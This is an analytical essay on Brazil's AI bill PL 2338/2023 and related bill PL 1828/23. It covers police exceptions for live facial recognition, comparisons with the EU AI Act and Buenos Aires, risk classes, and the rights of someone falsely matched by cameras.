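A court order could limit a search to one person, a few places and a few days, but an arrest warrant doesn't. The judge who signs a warrant decides that police may arrest a particular person, and usually has no reason to consider whether police should scan a whole stadium to find that person. Under the Senate's fourth exception, the warrant seems to be enough, so requiring a judge's involvement does little to protect everyone else.

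Time limits could narrow surveillance more. If police ran the cameras for three days instead of all year, they would scan over 99% fewer faces, assuming the same number of people passed each day. This is the best argument against the claim that exceptions don't narrow surveillance, but it applies only if the searches end.

Human review can catch a false match before a patrol sets out, so the wording of the 2023 bill is better than that of the April draft. But review doesn't catch every false match. Operators in São Paulo already review every alert, and police there still detain people over mistaken matches.

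Police could also delete a person's template within seconds if it doesn't match, which would make it harder to reconstruct where that person had been. The cameras would still have scanned everyone, and if the city kept the video, someone could recreate the templates later. Deletion would have to cover the footage or come with strict limits on searching it, and outside auditors would need to check that the data had been deleted.

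A total ban also has drawbacks. Smart Sampa has helped police find missing people and people wanted for homicide. Police would have found some of them anyway, and it isn't clear how many of the missing were in danger. But a ban would probably leave some people missing for longer and some violent fugitives free. The groups behind the amendment don't estimate this harm, and anyone who supports a ban should be willing to accept it.

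One compromise would allow live identification only for missing people and imminent threats to life, with a judge's order and a limit of a few days. This would keep the most valuable uses and end the permanent scanning of streets. The best objection is that cities would still buy and maintain the system, and a later Congress could add more exceptions. That fear is reasonable, since senators added an exception for warrants to this bill only about a year after Pacheco introduced it.

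### Europe, the UN and Buenos Aires

Moreira told Brasil de Fato that some countries had already banned facial recognition or were about to. She cited three precedents, none of which is a national ban.

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a ban on automatic facial recognition in public places. They did so in an advisory opinion on the first draft of the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act within days of Moreira's interview, but did not accept the full ban.

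The Act prohibits police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with three groups of exceptions:

1. Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Specific, imminent threats to life or safety, and threats of terrorist attack.
3. Finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

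An EU member state must first pass a law permitting police to use live biometric identification. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each search, although in an emergency police can start at once and apply within 24 hours.

The EU is now a precedent for exceptions, but its exceptions are much narrower than Brazil's. Police in the EU can't use live identification to find someone who owes child support. They also need a national law that allows its use, a requirement similar to the condition that Brazilian senators removed from the 2023 bill. If the Chamber copied the European rules, the campaign would not get its ban, but Brazilian police would have to give up much of their current use of live identification.

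The UN call Moreira cited was for a moratorium, as she said. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made it in September 2021. It supports stopping use of the technology now, but not the campaign's demand for a permanent ban on police use.

The Buenos Aires case is closer to what the campaign wants, because the city had to stop using a working system. Moreira said the court found the system illegal and ordered the collected data destroyed. But the judges objected mainly that the city had run it without the oversight its own laws required, and they left open its return under proper supervision. Brazilian lawyers could make a similar argument from the lack of a federal law, but only until one is passed.

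### PL 1828/23

A separate bill, PL 1828/23 by Deputy Rodrigo Gambale of São Paulo, might supply that law. It would set general rules for facial recognition by public bodies and by companies that run essential public services. The version by its rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr., was on the Chamber's agenda for the week of 14 July 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). This version would permit facial recognition cameras in bus, train and metro stations, on platforms, inside carriages, and in public streets and buildings. Searches for missing people would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, a fixed time limit and a way to audit them.

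The Chamber evidently passed the bill that July or August. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) shows that the Senate registered it on 1 September 2026 as a bill from the Chamber. At its last recorded step, the bill was waiting for the Senate to decide where to send it.

Bulhões's version also forbids "mass surveillance". If that means scanning everyone who passes, the bill would forbid the same cameras it permits, since live facial recognition on a street can't work any other way. If it means something narrower, such as tracking people's movements or storing their faces, police could probably carry on much as they do now. Judges would probably prefer the narrower meaning, because the broader one would leave much of the bill with no effect.

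PL 1828/23 could also weaken Moreira's legal argument. If it became law and covered the police, as its references to public bodies and streets suggest, she could no longer say that no law authorises the practice, though her objections about imprisonment and race would remain. Even if the campaign won its ban in the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, police might still use the cameras under PL 1828/23, because courts often apply a specific law over a general one.

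## Risk classes and individual rights in the bill

If the police exceptions survive, people whom the cameras wrongly match will depend on the rest of PL 2338/2023 for protection. The bill sorts AI systems by how much they could affect people's lives and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) explained after the Senate vote, and the rules get stricter as the risk rises. Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, a supplementary report from December 2024, proposed these classes and duties:

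| Class | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk (Article 13) | Social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons, live biometric identification outside the four exceptions | Nobody may develop, implement or use the system |
| High risk (Article 14) | Recruitment, access to benefits, medical diagnosis, police analysis of large datasets | Impact assessment before use, testing, documentation, measures against bias, human supervision |
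| Everything else | Spam filters, film recommendations | General duties to keep the system secure and respect people's basic rights |

Gomes also cut two passages on the integrity of information at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported, but neither dealt with policing.

Developers and users mostly classify their own systems, although regulators can overrule them. This self-assessment was compulsory in the 2023 bill but is treated as good practice in the Senate text. The coalition wants it made compulsory again. This seems sensible because a company that never assesses its system may not realise it has high-risk duties.

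Public bodies have extra duties when they use high-risk systems. They must record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. If an impact assessment finds serious risks that they can't substantially reduce, they must stop using the system. A Senado Federal document describes Amendment 132, which would have lifted public bodies' duties wherever those duties endangered public security or hampered investigations. Gomes didn't accept it. If he had, police could have invoked public security to avoid almost any of them.

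### The amendments of May 2024

In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its partner groups sent Gomes a set of amendments that would have deleted the police exceptions, as the campaign wanted, along with other changes. Moreira's name is not on the document. Most of the public record on these provisions comes from groups, so the arguments below are theirs and not necessarily hers.

The April 2024 draft prohibited implementing and using excessive-risk systems, but not developing or distributing them. The groups wanted the ban to cover all four activities, because they saw no justification for letting companies produce systems too dangerous to use. The Senate text adds development but not distribution. It also limits the ban on development by exempting research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

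The April draft was fairly permissive on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It prohibited them only if they didn't allow meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated international humanitarian law. The groups wanted to remove these conditions. They argued that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to machines, and that the draft could lead to police use inside Brazil. They also thought any detailed rules should be set in a separate law, after a longer public debate.

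The Senate text's ban on autonomous weapons doesn't have those conditions. But the bill doesn't apply to AI developed and used only for national defence, so it would constrain the police much more than the army. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes that defence systems should at least have to respect due process and the bill's principles.

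### What a fixed list protects

The 2023 bill listed 14 high-risk uses. The April 2024 draft replaced the list with criteria, such as how many people a system affects and whether its harm is reversible. A new network of regulators, the SIA, would decide which uses met them. The groups asked lawmakers to restore 10 of the 14 uses and keep the criteria for adding others. They complained that without a list, Brazilians would have weaker guarantees than Europeans, whose AI Act contains one.

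The groups' main example was health care. The 2023 bill treated all health applications as high risk, but the April draft had regulators consider them only where they put people's physical integrity at risk. The groups replied that hospital administration and patient care are too closely connected to separate. They cited an automated calculation that assessed Black patients' kidney function differently and left them at the bottom of the transplant list for years.

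The developer of such a tool could argue that it only produces a number and poses no physical risk. A fixed list covering all health applications would rule out this argument, and the developer would have to look for bias before hospitals used the tool. The list would also apply as soon as the law did, whereas criteria have little effect until a regulator applies them. The kidney case is an imperfect example, though, because the calculation was a fixed formula and might not count as AI under the bill.

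The Senate restored a list, now with 12 uses, but it includes health tools only if they pose a relevant risk to physical or mental integrity. This keeps much of the condition the groups had objected to. The list omits credit scoring, which was in the 2023 bill and the groups' amendment.

The Senate's high-risk list also excludes monitoring students purely for security, so a school that scanned faces at its gate for that purpose might have no high-risk duties. The groups had warned that facial recognition in schools could inhibit children's development, citing a report that schools in Paraná monitored pupils' emotions. Regulators could still add security monitoring of students to the list, because harm to children's development is one of the criteria for extending it.

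### Police uses without a risk class

The groups left biometric identification and predictive policing off their high-risk list because they wanted both in the excessive-risk class. This made sense only if Congress prohibited both practices completely. The police exceptions survived, which left the permitted uses without a risk class.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a 2025 briefing for deputies, says the permitted uses are in a "normative limbo" because the bill gives neither their risk level nor the governance rules that apply to them. The 2023 bill listed biometric identification as high risk, but the Senate text lists biometric systems only when they recognise emotions. The coalition is right about the gap, but its amendment would have left the same gap if senators had kept the exceptions. A safer amendment would have prohibited live identification and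 classified any biometric use that remained legal as high risk.

Recorded images are an even bigger problem. Article 13 doesn't prohibit searching old footage because that isn't live identification, and Article 14 doesn't clearly list it either.

The one partial remedy is Article 23, which requires public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using biometric systems to identify people. The rule is part of an article on high-risk systems, so police could argue that it doesn't cover their cameras. This argument is weak because Article 25 already requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems, so the rule would add very little if it covered only those systems. But a court or regulator would probably have to settle the question.

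The bill is also inconsistent on predictive policing. Article 13 prohibits assessing people's personality or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime. Article 14 allows administrative authorities to predict offences from profiles of individuals in their investigations, and classifies this use as high risk. The coalition wants to move it to the prohibited uses in Article 13. It also wants to prohibit emotion recognition in public places, because people express emotions differently and software can't reliably infer them from a face.

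### Industry and the burden of proof

CIPL (2024), a think tank with corporate members, supported regulating AI by risk but objected to outright prohibitions and fixed high-risk categories. It asked for a rebuttable presumption, under which a company could show that its system was less dangerous than its category suggested. This would spare companies with harmless systems some expensive paperwork. But it would favor companies with good lawyers, and people affected by a system would rarely be able to challenge the company's evidence.

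An amendment published by Senado Federal would have classed a system as high risk only if it alone determined the outcome, which would have left few systems in that class. Smart Sampa would probably have been excluded even if Congress had listed police cameras as high risk, because an operator checks each match before sending a patrol. The Senate text has a narrower exclusion, for systems that don't influence or determine a decision, and a face match clearly influences a police stop.

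A rigid list can also go out of date, so Gomes let regulators add uses, and argued that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky systems weren't on it. The coalition also wants a list that regulators can update, and in May 2024 it was willing to let sector regulators make exceptions. The disagreement is therefore about who has to prove that a system is risky or safe.

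Companies won several concessions on which systems count as high risk. Gomes took internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list, calling the wording too generic, and a developer can ask a regulator to recognise that its system isn't high risk. Regulators must also hear the affected industries before adding a use to the list.

FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, says that Brazil's lack of specific AI rules creates legal uncertainty. This concern partly supports using a list, because a company can check a list more easily than it can predict how a regulator will apply a dozen criteria. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argues that regulation would make room for responsible innovation while preventing AI from perpetuating structural discrimination.

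### The rights of affected people

Article 5 gives anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk class, the right to know that they are interacting with AI, to have their privacy and data protected, and not to suffer unlawful discrimination, which includes the correction of biased systems. Article 6 gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it.

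*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) was more generous than the Senate text. It didn't limit explanations to high-risk systems, and it set a deadline of 15 days for them, which could double in complex cases. The Senate text requires an explanation only within a "reasonable" time. Pacheco's bill also let people correct outdated data and contest any AI decision that significantly affected them.

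Coalizão Direitos na Rede regards the list of rights as non-negotiable but wants to strengthen it. In the edition of its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* on rights, the coalition asks for information about a system's capabilities and limits, and for human participation in decisions by any AI system. It also wants people to be able to refuse to let developers train AI on their data. The Senate text waives human supervision where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the coalition wants to keep such systems off the market.

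Its most important proposal for policing is to extend the Article 6 rights to any system that has caused harm or put someone in danger, regardless of risk class. Someone wrongly stopped by the police could then demand an explanation without first proving that the cameras were high risk.

### Ana's false match

Suppose a camera in a metro station matches Ana, who isn't wanted, to a woman with an outstanding warrant. Officers stop her on the platform, take her to a police station and release her two hours later. The AI bill would apply, because it exempts national defence but not public security. It is less clear what Ana could do with her rights under the bill.

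Before the stop, Ana's right to information should mean that she sees a sign about the cameras. The bill protects people whom a system affects even indirectly, so her argument would be stronger than a police claim that walking past a camera isn't an "interaction" with AI. The sign wouldn't help her much if she had to take the train to work. The right to non-discrimination could help more, since a court could order police to correct a system that wrongly matched Black women more often. But someone would first have to measure the errors by race, and São Paulo and Rio don't have adequate data.

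The most useful protection during the stop is human review. Article 13 requires a public official to review the match in all permitted police uses, whatever their risk class. If an operator compares the photographs carefully before sending a patrol, Ana may never be stopped. But the Senate text, like the April draft, doesn't specify when the review must happen. Her right to an explanation wouldn't help on the platform either, because the police could explain later.

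After her release, Ana could learn from an explanation which photograph the system matched her to, how similar the faces were and whether anyone had checked the match. She could also contest the match, which wouldn't undo the stop but might prevent another one. Police in Aracaju stopped the same innocent woman more than once at one festival. But these rights belong to people affected by high-risk systems, and the police could argue that their cameras aren't in that class.

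Ana could also sue for damages. Under Gomes's text, judges must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a much weaker position or if how the system works makes the case too expensive to prove. The police might then have to show that they had acted properly. The log of who used the system would be valuable evidence, if the court accepted that the police had to keep one.

If the warrant had named Ana but a court had already cancelled it, the face match would be correct and contesting it would be pointless. She would need the watchlist corrected. Pacheco's bill gave people an explicit right to correct outdated data used by AI. Articles 5 and 6 of the Senate text instead rely on data protection law, but the LGPD largely leaves policing to a law that Congress hasn't passed. This omission is serious because many of São Paulo's wrongful detentions came from outdated warrants.

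Privacy and data protection are separate interests, although Article 5 puts them together. Privacy limits what others may learn about a person's life, while data protection governs how an organisation collects, uses and shares information about that person, even when it isn't secret. Everyone on the platform can see Ana's face, but that doesn't determine whether police may turn it into a template, keep it or give it to another agency.

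Moreira's questions about who chooses the names on a watchlist and which agencies share facial data are of this sort. Ana can't answer them by contesting one match, and even if she got her template deleted, the cameras would keep scanning everyone else. Article 11 lets people defend their rights collectively in court, so public defenders or an association could challenge the whole system. They would still need a rule to enforce, and the bill has no detailed rules on who may be put on a watchlist or which agencies may share it.
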